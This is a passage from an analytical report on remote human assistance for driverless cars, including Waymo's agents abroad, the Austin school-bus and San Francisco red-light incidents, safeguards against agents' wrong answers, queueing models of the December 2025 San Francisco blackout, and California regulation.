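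Agents' working hours vary widely between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's spend about seven and a half hours at their screens, and the shifts Waymo lists last nine hours. None of the companies gave evidence that its hours keep agents accurate. The AVSC has since published a second guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train, qualify and assess their agents.

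Six of the companies require an American driving licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of its total, need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise.

### The dispute over agents in the Philippines

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Markey objected that people overseas were influencing vehicles on American roads. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), he cited delayed information, unfamiliar roads and the risk of cyberattacks. He also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on cheaper labour abroad. None of the other six companies uses agents overseas.

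Peña replied that the agents give guidance and never drive. Waymo wrote in its letter that agents abroad learn local road rules, speak good English, and undergo drug tests and driving record checks. Agents in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police. The company also argued that a mix of local and international centres lets it provide help around the clock.

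Some press coverage blurred the distinction between advice and driving. In *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, Sims first described the cars as "switching control" to remote drivers, but the site later corrected this.

Markey's objection about delay is weak for confirmations, since using an agent abroad adds only about 0.2 seconds to the exchange. His staff raise a stronger objection, which is that a foreign licence cannot replace an American one because road rules differ. The rules for dark signals differ a great deal between countries. How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent in Manila can see whether a lamp is lit as well as one in Phoenix can, but approving a plan to enter the intersection requires knowing the local rule. Waymo could address much of the objection by limiting agents abroad to factual questions about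 signals. Waymo does not specify in its letter who answers those questions now.

Markey's staff warn that centres abroad may be subject to foreign laws on data protection and cybersecurity. This security concern has little to do with what the agent knows. Waymo encrypts its connections and lets agents use only the tools they are certified for, which reduces the risk of misuse but does not change which country's courts and police have authority over a centre.

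New laws may not settle the dispute, because several depend on whether the agent is driving. From July 2028, California will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). If Waymo's agents count only as advisers, the rule may not apply to them. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a federal bill on driverless trucks with similar conditions for remote assistants who "actually perform the driving task". A broader proposal in Washington, DC, would let the city's regulator require a driving licence for remote operators and limit their hours, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

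## Catching wrong answers from remote agents

When remote agents only answer factual questions about a signal, the ADS still does the driving, but a wrong answer can send the car into traffic. This appears to have happened in two Waymo incidents, one at a red light and one at a school bus.

### The red light in San Francisco

On a January morning in 2024, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection in San Francisco began to move forward on a red light. As it entered the intersection, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. There was no contact, and nobody reported an injury.

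These details come from Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, publicly available as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024). The report lists the driver or operator as "None" and doesn't mention a remote agent or explain why the car moved.

The evidence that an agent was involved is second-hand. Koopman quotes a March 2024 Forbes article that gave the cause as "an incorrect command from a remote operator, as reported by Waymo". An agent's mistake is therefore the best-supported explanation, although a company might find it easier to admit a human error than a software fault.

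It is not clear what the agent did. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman takes the incident as a sign that Waymo's agents help identify a light's colour. That is plausible, but the agent may instead have approved a plan or suggested a path.

Waymo filed the crash report because a passenger said that the moped might have been damaged. Without that remark, there might be no federal record of the event. Zoox told Markey that its crash reports would show whether an agent had played any role, but Waymo's report shows that a filing can omit this. Markey also asked the companies about incidents to which remote help had contributed. Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information, and Tesla did not answer the question in its published letter. So nobody outside the companies can calculate how often agents give wrong answers.

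In May 2026, a Waymo car crossed on a dimmed red light in Dallas. Waymo's explanation to FOX 4 was about the light, and the station did not report that an agent was involved, so this is not a documented third case.

### The school bus in Austin

The second incident is much better documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating it as case HWY26FH007. The agency's preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

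At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it, but nobody crashed.

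This incident is the closest documented parallel to a wrong answer about a traffic signal. The car stopped correctly, sent a remote agent a query about whether a set of warning lights was active, and moved off after an incorrect reply. The weather was clear and the agent was in the United States, so poor visibility and a slow overseas connection are unlikely to explain the error.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote that the car passed the bus after relying on the agent's incorrect information. This is probably right, but the NTSB has so far published only the sequence of events, and the car might have moved off anyway. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NHTSA is still reviewing whether the fix Waymo completed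 in November 2025 worked.

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating similar events on 14 January and 25 March. Talk1370 reported the second of these in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

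### What the car can reject

According to Markey's staff, all seven companies gave assurances that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it checks this in every software release. Motional gave an object in the planned path as an example of when its ADS would ignore advice. Tesla's letter offers less assurance than the staff's summary implies, because it describes limits on speed and checks on the connection and the vehicle, but no check on whether the advice is right.

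Such checks protect better against obstacles than against a wrong answer about something the car was unsure of, as both incidents show. In San Francisco, the collision check seems to have worked, since the car braked when it detected the moped. But the check could not detect that the light was red, and the rider still fell. A rider travelling at 25 miles per hour, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, needs about 29 metres to stop. The rider therefore has to brake before knowing whether the car will. In Austin, apparently nothing was in the car's path, so a collision check would not have stopped it, even though the law requires drivers to wait in case a child steps out.

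How far the car should resist a false answer depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents are right 99 times out of 100 whatever the light's state, and that their errors are independent of the car's. If the agent answers "not red", Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance of red before the answer | Chance of red after "not red" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
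| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The car should clearly rely on its own reading over the agent's only in the last row, where its confidence in red is so high that it would hardly need help. The second row still matters in practice, because an 8% chance of entering on red is far too high under the 99% threshold used earlier. A car that had estimated a 90% chance of red should therefore stay stopped and repeat its request. The ADS can do this only if it combines the agent's answer with its own evidence instead of replacing its estimate with that answer.

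Koopman doubts that the car's own evidence would have much effect on its decision. In his thought experiment, a car stops at a light and sends a remote operator the question "Is this light green or red?" The company's software treats the reply as one of many inputs to a machine learning system. Koopman argues that the car would still almost certainly go if the operator answered "green", because the answer was meant to settle the light's colour.

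Waymo's Peña told senators that an agent's guidance is "just one additional input" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention From*). Peña and Koopman could both be right, since one input can decide the outcome when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

### How agents come to give wrong answers

The NTSB has not explained why the agent in Austin answered "No", but its account suggests some possibilities. One is that the agent could not see the bus's signals clearly. The three vehicles that overtook the bus drove between it and the Waymo, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms. They passed before the car sent its question, so this matters only if the agent was looking at older images. The bus's flashing lights may also have looked unlit if the agent saw only a still picture or a stuttering video.

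The question may also have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" asks about two facts at once. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle does not look like a school bus or because its lights seem to be off, and the ADS has no way to distinguish the two. If anything, the wording invited a "Yes", which would have kept the car where it was. "Signal dark, confirm?" is worse in this respect because it suggests the answer that lets the car go.

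Other drivers may have misled the agent too. Four had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, so someone glancing at the traffic could easily have concluded that the bus was not loading. Cross traffic is often good evidence of a signal's state, but here the passing drivers were misleading. If they had also made the car doubt its own reading, the agent's answer was not independent confirmation.

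Agents also work under time pressure. Waymo measures their correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include how long they take to resolve a request. During the San Francisco blackout, requests quickly overwhelmed Waymo's agents, according to a company attorney quoted in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Koopman says that an agent who joins a scene at short notice may not have time to understand it, and starts with less awareness than somebody in the car.

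*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. Remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. These cases don't give an error rate for agents who answer questions, which is a different task, but they show that people make mistakes even when they watch the road continuously. A driverless car has no safety driver on board to correct those mistakes.

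Agents and the ADS can also rely on each other too much. An agent who has learned that the ADS rejects unsafe advice may check less carefully, while the ADS may treat the agent's answer as final. Routine makes this worse. If the car's reading is right in 999 of 1,000 confirmation requests, an agent who approves every one without looking will score 99.9% for accuracy.

### Safeguards and the delay they add

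The companies have not published how much delay each safeguard would add, so the times below are estimates. These estimates assume that half of an agent's answers take three seconds each and the other half take seven, an average of five.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question about one fact | Leading or ambiguous wording | None, or about 2 seconds for each extra question |
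| Second agent, at the same time | One person's slip | About 1 second |
| Second agent, after the first | One person's slip | About 5 seconds |
| Expiry time on the answer | Stale picture | None, or 5 to 6 seconds to ask again |
| Fresh sensor check | A lamp that has changed or come into view | Up to 1.5 seconds |
| Slow entry | Cross traffic the car could not see | About 1.4 seconds |
| Log of each answer and movement | Repeats of the same mistake | None |

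Wording questions neutrally is the easiest safeguard. In Austin, the car could have sent the remote agent two separate questions, one on whether any red lights were flashing and one on whether a stop arm was out. This would also have made a mistake easier to spot, because the lights and the arm normally operate together and the answers should match.

A second agent helps most if neither agent can see the other's answer. Two agents watching the same video will still share some errors. If the second agent also makes one in ten of the first agent's errors, a second opinion prevents the other nine-tenths. Under the earlier cost model, where an agent's help leaves one error in 50,000, that reduction would be worth nine seconds of waiting. Asking both agents at once adds only about one second of waiting, though it doubles the staff time.

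The company can limit that burden by requiring a second opinion only for answers that would release the car from a stop. Those answers need the check more because a false "not red" can put the car in front of moving traffic, and a false "red" just wastes time. In Austin, only "No" would have needed a second opinion. If the two agents disagree, the car should stay stopped while a supervisor looks.

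The expiry times proposed earlier address answers based on outdated images. May Mobility told Markey that its system already prevents vehicles from executing expired commands, although it described this as a security measure. Expiry would probably not have helped in Austin. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so the remote agent's answer appears to have been wrong from the start.

A fresh sensor check would have been more likely to catch the wrong answer. A second and a half is long enough to see a flashing lamp, and the check adds no delay if the car keeps watching while it waits. The check should also continue after the car starts moving, because the car's view often improves as it gets closer. If the car then sees a stop arm or a red lamp, it should discard the agent's answer and stop if it safely can. But if low sun is hiding the lamp, another look from the same place will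 not help.

Slow entry limits the harm when the other checks fail. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2.5 metres per second squared takes four seconds to travel the 20 metres needed to clear an intersection. Holding it to 5 miles per hour for the first 5 metres adds about 1.4 seconds. At the end of those 5 metres, it can stop within half a metre by braking at 5 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 metres without the limit. However, the slower car spends longer in the intersection, and it can still frighten somebody into braking if it enters on red, as the San Francisco rider fell even though the car stopped.

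Having a second agent answer at the same time, running a full sensor check and entering the intersection slowly would together add about four seconds. That delay is modest when the light might be red, at least while agents are available.

Logs can help the company find the cause of a mistake, though they cannot prevent the first one. Aurora links each session to the agent's user ID, and May Mobility records agents' screens and adds their proposals to the vehicle's log. Koopman wants companies to keep auditable records of who took part in each interaction. For a wrong answer about a signal, the log should also contain the exact question, the picture the agent saw and when the camera took it, the car's estimate before and after the answer, and when the car moved. Such a record could help investigators work out whether the car in Austin would have gone without the agent's reply.

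A company can also measure agents' accuracy by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work. No car has to wait for these tests. If the scenes are varied and representative, an agent who answers 3,000 in a row correctly has an error rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At five seconds each, that takes just over four hours, which the company could spread over several weeks. It should also run a separate set in which the car's reading is often wrong, to quickly identify agents who approve everything.

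## Preparing for many cars needing help at once

Second opinions and fresh sensor checks delay an answer by only a few seconds when agents are free. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's agents received far more requests than they could answer promptly, and some of the company's cars remained stopped at dark signals until an agent responded.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

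A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity customers in the city, according to Fortune. In its January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo wrote that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the agency that runs San Francisco's streets and public transport. The two filings together give this timeline:

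| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo blocks its way |
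| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of the crews |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. During the Grant Avenue fire, a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

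SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The true numbers were probably higher, because staff have little time to file reports in an emergency.

Most crossings still went well. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company wrote that its cars had no notable trouble in the early hours of the outage. But the firefighters' experience at 2:20 and the hotline calls from about 3:00 show that some cars were stuck before the surge.

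Waymo has not explained why requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall may be part of the reason, since the sun set just before five that day and an unlit signal is much harder to see in the dark.

### Vehicles or stoppages?

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, an average of almost two for each of the 829 cars it had in the area. Some cars probably stopped many times and others not at all. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) was therefore mistaken when it wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled.

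SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is more reliable. Waymo told the regulator that over 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself and that the rest of the cars were retrieved manually. With 1,593 stoppages, that means at most 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure. Waymo added that some of the cars its staff retrieved had parked out of the way of traffic.

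The stoppage count is a poor measure of disruption. It includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The company had initially withheld even the total as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

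### Waymo's explanation and outside speculation

Waymo says the dark signals caused a spike in confirmation requests, so agents fell behind and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Before Waymo published this explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes of the traffic jams, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, preventing help from reaching the cars. The agents might have reached the cars, but the ADS rejected all their suggestions. Or the company might have managed its queue badly, which can cause much longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Smith had seen this weakness in queue management elsewhere in the industry.

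Waymo reported that its agents were still answering, only more slowly, which is inconsistent with a complete loss of communications. Local dropouts remain possible. Nothing Waymo or the city has published indicates that the cars were rejecting advice.

Poor queue management is harder to rule out. Enough requests will overwhelm any queue, but handling them in a bad order makes the result worse. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In that situation, answering a car at the back doesn't help until the car in front has moved. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a system for ranking operational problems by priority. This suggests that the old arrangements needed improvement.

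### The March hearing and Waymo's changes

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, took full responsibility for what he called "communication gaps" with the city. He said Waymo had not stopped the service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations first. Waymo also found that the electricity supplier's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

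Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out for its cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo told the regulator in writing only that the marking reduces requests, and gave no figure.

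The company also told the committee that it had given its hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would have more capacity for emergencies or, according to SFCTA, how many agents it had for each car. Two weeks earlier, though, Waymo had published figures showing about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Those agents serve every city and include the team that deals with crashes and emergency services, so fewer than 70 would have been available for confirmations in San Francisco. The figures are from February and may not match staffing on the night of the blackout.

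### Why average staffing fails

Suppose that 800 cars each send a request about once every 80 minutes, independently of one another. The agents will receive about 10 requests a minute on average, and more than 20 in only about one minute in 600. A team of 20 agents who each handle one request a minute will therefore rarely have a queue.

Independent requests also become easier to staff for as a fleet grows. If the fleet quadruples, the average number of requests quadruples too, but the typical variation around it only doubles. The company can therefore assign more cars to each agent without making anyone wait longer.

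This saving disappears when a single event causes all the requests. In a blackout, a fleet four times as large produces a surge four times as large. Yet four hours at 20 times the normal rate add less than 1% to a year's requests, so a manager who looks only at the yearly average could conclude that the team is the right size.

### A queue of 800 cars

In a hypothetical blackout, a company has 800 cars in the affected district and 20 agents, or one for every 40 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Each request takes an agent one minute. After getting an answer, a car drives for four minutes before it reaches another dark signal and needs help again.

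The 20 agents clear 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to answer all 800 cars once. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for four minutes, spends one minute with an agent and waits for the other 35. Since 20 cars join the queue each minute and each waits 35 minutes, about 700 cars are waiting at any time. Another 20 are with an agent and only 80 are driving.

In general, for *N* cars and *c* agents who take *s* minutes per request, with *d* minutes of driving between requests, the wait is

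*Ns*/*c* − *s* − *d*

as long as this is above zero. The result depends strongly on *d*:

| Driving time between requests | Wait for an agent | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 35 minutes | 700 |
| 10 minutes | 29 minutes | 580 |
| 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 380 |
| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 180 |
| 80 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |

The last row differs from the first only in how often cars request help. Demand is about 10 requests a minute, so half the agents are free at any moment.

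The queue also forms quickly. If all 800 cars are driving when the signals fail together, about 500 are waiting after five minutes and 640 after ten. The queue stops growing at about 700 cars because cars that are stopped and waiting send no new requests.

The example assumes that every car can move as soon as it has an answer. On a real street, many would be stuck behind a car that was still waiting, so the jam would be worse. But some cars would resolve their own requests or park.

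In an earlier filing against the expansion of driverless services, San Francisco warned that incidents would grow at least in proportion to the number of cars. If the number of agents stays the same, the queue in a surge grows faster than the number of cars. Twenty agents can serve about 100 cars here before a lasting queue forms, and every car beyond that joins the queue. Increasing the number of cars fourfold, from 200 to 800, therefore increases the number waiting sevenfold, from about 100 to about 700.

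### Comparing the remedies

The same model can be used to compare ways of shortening the queue:

| Change to the example | Cars waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | 620 |
| 40 agents instead of 20 | 600 |
| 70 agents | 450 |
| Half the cars withdrawn | 300 |
| 200 agents | Almost none |
| One request every 80 minutes | Almost none |
| One answer shared by all cars at an intersection | Almost none |

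Moderate improvements help little. If the cars request help half as often, the agents still clear only 20 requests a minute, and each car drives for eight minutes per cycle instead of four. The queue disappears only when demand falls below what the agents can handle, which here means cutting requests by about nine-tenths.

Software can reduce requests for help by that much. A car that needs help at one dark signal in 20, instead of at every one, requests it every 80 minutes rather than every four. Waymo is attempting this by marking blackout regions. The advantage is that the change works immediately for every car, provided that the cars still request help when their evidence conflicts.

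Sharing answers works because the workload then depends on the number of intersections, not the number of cars. Suppose the district has 100 dark intersections and each answer stays valid for 20 minutes. Agents then have to check only five intersections a minute. Even if two agents check each one to guard against mistakes, this takes only half of the team. The first round takes about 10 minutes because all 100 intersections need checking at once.

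A shared answer should state only that no lamp is lit, and any mistake in it spreads to every car that uses it. A lamp can be working on one approach to an intersection but not on another, so the agents need pictures from every side.

At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for Waymo to expand its staff and have a much larger workforce available in emergencies. Reserve agents would help, but in the example it would take about 180 of them on top of the original 20. They would also have to start within minutes, because 500 cars are waiting after five minutes. Supervisors, trainers and agents who normally handle other tasks could start that fast if they kept their certificates up to date. Such a reserve makes more sense for the difficult cases that remain after software has removed the routine ones.

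### Deciding which car to help first

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. It can greatly reduce the harm, although it does not increase the number of cars that agents can help. Suppose that one request in 20 comes from a car in a bad place, such as across the exit of a fire station. In the example, an agent becomes free every three seconds on average, so these cars would wait a few seconds if they went to the front of the queue. The other cars would wait about 37 minutes instead of 35.

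A sensible ranking divides the harm a waiting car causes per minute by the time an agent needs to help it. If a car blocking an ambulance does 60 times as much harm per minute as one on a quiet street, it should go first even if helping it takes six times as long. The harm should include delays to everything stuck behind the car, so the figure for a robotaxi at the head of a line of five should count all five. This would address the problem Smith noticed. Each car's rank should also rise slowly as it waits, so that cars on quiet streets eventually get help.

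*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ranks cars automatically. Each car sends a compact list of the lanes around it, the nearby road users with their predicted paths, and its own planned path. An AI model in a data centre turns this into a short description for the remote agent and an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

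The message is about 40 kilobytes, 625 times smaller than the raw camera images. On a public 5G network it arrived in 80 to 200 milliseconds, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the images. The smaller size could help in a power cut, when heavy phone use may slow the network. The model took another 4.4 seconds on average to produce its answer.

The researchers trained and tested the model on recorded drives from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They kept most of the human drivers' paths and replaced the rest with unsuitable ones, such as one that speeds up towards the car in front. Another AI model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people checked and corrected them.

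Peng and colleagues counted a score as a failure if it was below the human-checked score or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed in 12.12% of the 1,982 test cases (about 240), compared with 15.14% (about 300) for the standard model it was built on, which received the same information as text. This is a useful improvement, but about one score in eight was still wrong. The failure rate combines underestimates, which could leave a dangerous situation unattended, with overestimates, which mostly waste an agent's time. The researchers caution that the models had not all been adapted to the task in the same way, so the comparison is not controlled.

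FleetAgent's scale is a poor fit for a blackout because it rates how safe a car's plan is, not how much the car is blocking traffic. A robotaxi waiting at a dark signal has a safe but inefficient plan, so it would probably score about 5 whether the road behind it was empty or full of buses. The researchers tested the software only on recorded data, and no remote agent has used it to choose between waiting cars. To rate obstruction, a company could start with simple rules based on facts it already has, such as whether the car is inside an intersection or on a bus route, and how many vehicles are behind it.

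### Withdrawing the fleet

Taking cars off the road reduces requests, but the cars must first drive back to the depot. In the example, a car 12 minutes' drive from the depot needs help three times on the way. For 800 cars that is 2,400 requests, enough to keep 20 agents busy for two hours. This may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

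It is better to stop accepting new trips, have empty cars park nearby, out of traffic, and bring them back gradually. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. Cars with riders can finish their trips if the route is clear, or stop somewhere safe to let them out. The plan also needs an alternative to the depots, since a power cut can disable the depots too, as it did that afternoon.

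The decision to suspend service has to come early. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge, but the queue in the example almost reaches its full length after 15 minutes. A company could set an automatic trigger, such as pausing new trips in a district when the expected wait for an agent exceeds one minute. False alarms would cost it some fares, but a late decision would leave cars stopped in the road.

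Forecasts make it much easier to withdraw cars from service. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, before heavy rain and expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Rain had stalled several of its cars the week before. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie had discussed the forecast with the company and welcomed the pause.

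Smith sees withdrawal as a short-term solution at best. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he says that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. His objection will become stronger as people come to depend on these services. But while other transport is available, a robotaxi that stays parked probably does less harm than one that blocks an ambulance.

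### When agents cannot solve the problem

Mass stoppages can have causes other than a surge in requests for remote help. In Wuhan in 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at about nine in the evening. After a preliminary investigation, police blamed a "system malfunction" but gave no further detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Nobody reported an injury. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with no traffic lights, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides.

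One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger pressed an SOS button before getting out alone. More agents to confirm signals would not have helped, because the cars' driving system had failed. Passengers needed people who could reach them and make the road safe. A company can also limit such failures by installing new software on a small part of its fleet at a time and by avoiding any single server that can stop every car, although the police statement does not show whether either measure would have helped in Wuhan.

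In August 2023, about 10 Cruise robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise said at the time that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, which delayed its contact with the cars. If so, the agents may have had time to help but no way to reach the cars. The remedies are to connect cars through several networks and to make them able to leave the lane without help.

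On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were caught in heavy traffic around San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of battery in the road. Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* reports that Waymo had prepared by reducing its service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre. These measures did not prevent the jam. A remote agent cannot help a car with a flat battery, so the company has to monitor charge levels across the fleet and take cars out of a jam while they can still drive.

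These cases need different responses, so a company needs to identify the cause within minutes. A sudden rise in requests for help with signals suggests a power cut. If many cars in one area lose their connection, the cause is probably the network. If cars on different networks and streets report the same internal fault, the cause is probably the software. Several of these problems can happen at once, particularly after an earthquake.

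### Hotlines for the emergency services

On the day of the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent waiting, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to answer within 30 seconds.

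Like the confirmations, the hotline failed because one event led to many requests at once. It had also failed one afternoon in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Mayor Lurie had to contact the company himself during the blackout too.

Phone calls are a slow way to report stuck cars, since each call usually concerns one location. Waymo already knows where its cars are and how long they have been stationary. If it sent the city a live map of the stopped cars during an emergency, dispatchers could route ambulances around them and mark the ones that most urgently needed to move. SFMTA has asked for data on the number, length and location of stoppages, but mainly to help plan for future emergencies.

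### Who should move a stopped car

City officials and Waymo agree that the company has relied too much on firefighters and police officers to move its cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that firefighters and police had become "a default roadside assistance" and that this could delay help for people whose lives are in danger. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved during the blackout. SFMTA recorded at least four such incidents and believes that is an undercount. Smith calls this work a public subsidy to the companies.

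The company should therefore bear the main responsibility, but its crews may be far away or stuck in the same traffic. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, cites engineering professor Missy Cummings's figure of about 20 minutes on average to resolve each stoppage. At that rate, 63 retrievals would take 21 hours of work, or about two hours for 10 crews, not counting travel between cars. Crews that wait near hospitals and fire stations when a blackout begins would reach the most harmful stoppages sooner. At the hearing, supervisors and Waymo also discussed paying workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. Those workers are already spread across the city, but they would need training and secure access to the vehicles.

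Sometimes a firefighter is the only person close enough to move a driverless car. According to SFMTA, a crew whose way is blocked by one first tries hand signals. If the car does not respond, the firefighters speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If nobody can reposition the car remotely, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step takes time, and most depend on company staff being available. GSMinfo reports that police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

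In a mass stoppage, emergency workers need a way to move the cars without waiting for the company. After the 4 July jam, Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. An override that needs the company's help is least useful when the company's staff and network are already overloaded. The override should work without a connection, require a secure key or code to prevent theft, and show emergency workers whether anybody is on board. Vehicles without a steering wheel need a simple low-speed control so that workers can move them.

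SFMTA also wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and rehearse them together. It asked the state's utilities regulator to make this an early priority. *Track 1A Decision*, proposed in September by one of the regulator's commissioners (Baker, 2026), instead covers matters such as permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Waymo had argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address in that proceeding. The delayed ambulance is a strong reason to disagree, because Waymo's new alerts and blackout markings do not guarantee that someone can quickly move the next car that blocks an ambulance.

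## Meeting the legal requirements

Since 1 July 2026, driverless-car companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. No such limit applies to a remote agent's response when a car needs help with a dark traffic signal. Laws elsewhere differ on who may give remote help, what the car must do without it, how fast the operator must respond, and who is responsible for a signal violation.

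### California's two regulators

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. The DMV adopted a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

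The new rules took effect after the San Francisco blackout, but their main emergency duties come from an earlier law, AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after complaints from the city's public safety officials. The blackout happened between two rounds of public comment on the DMV's draft rules.

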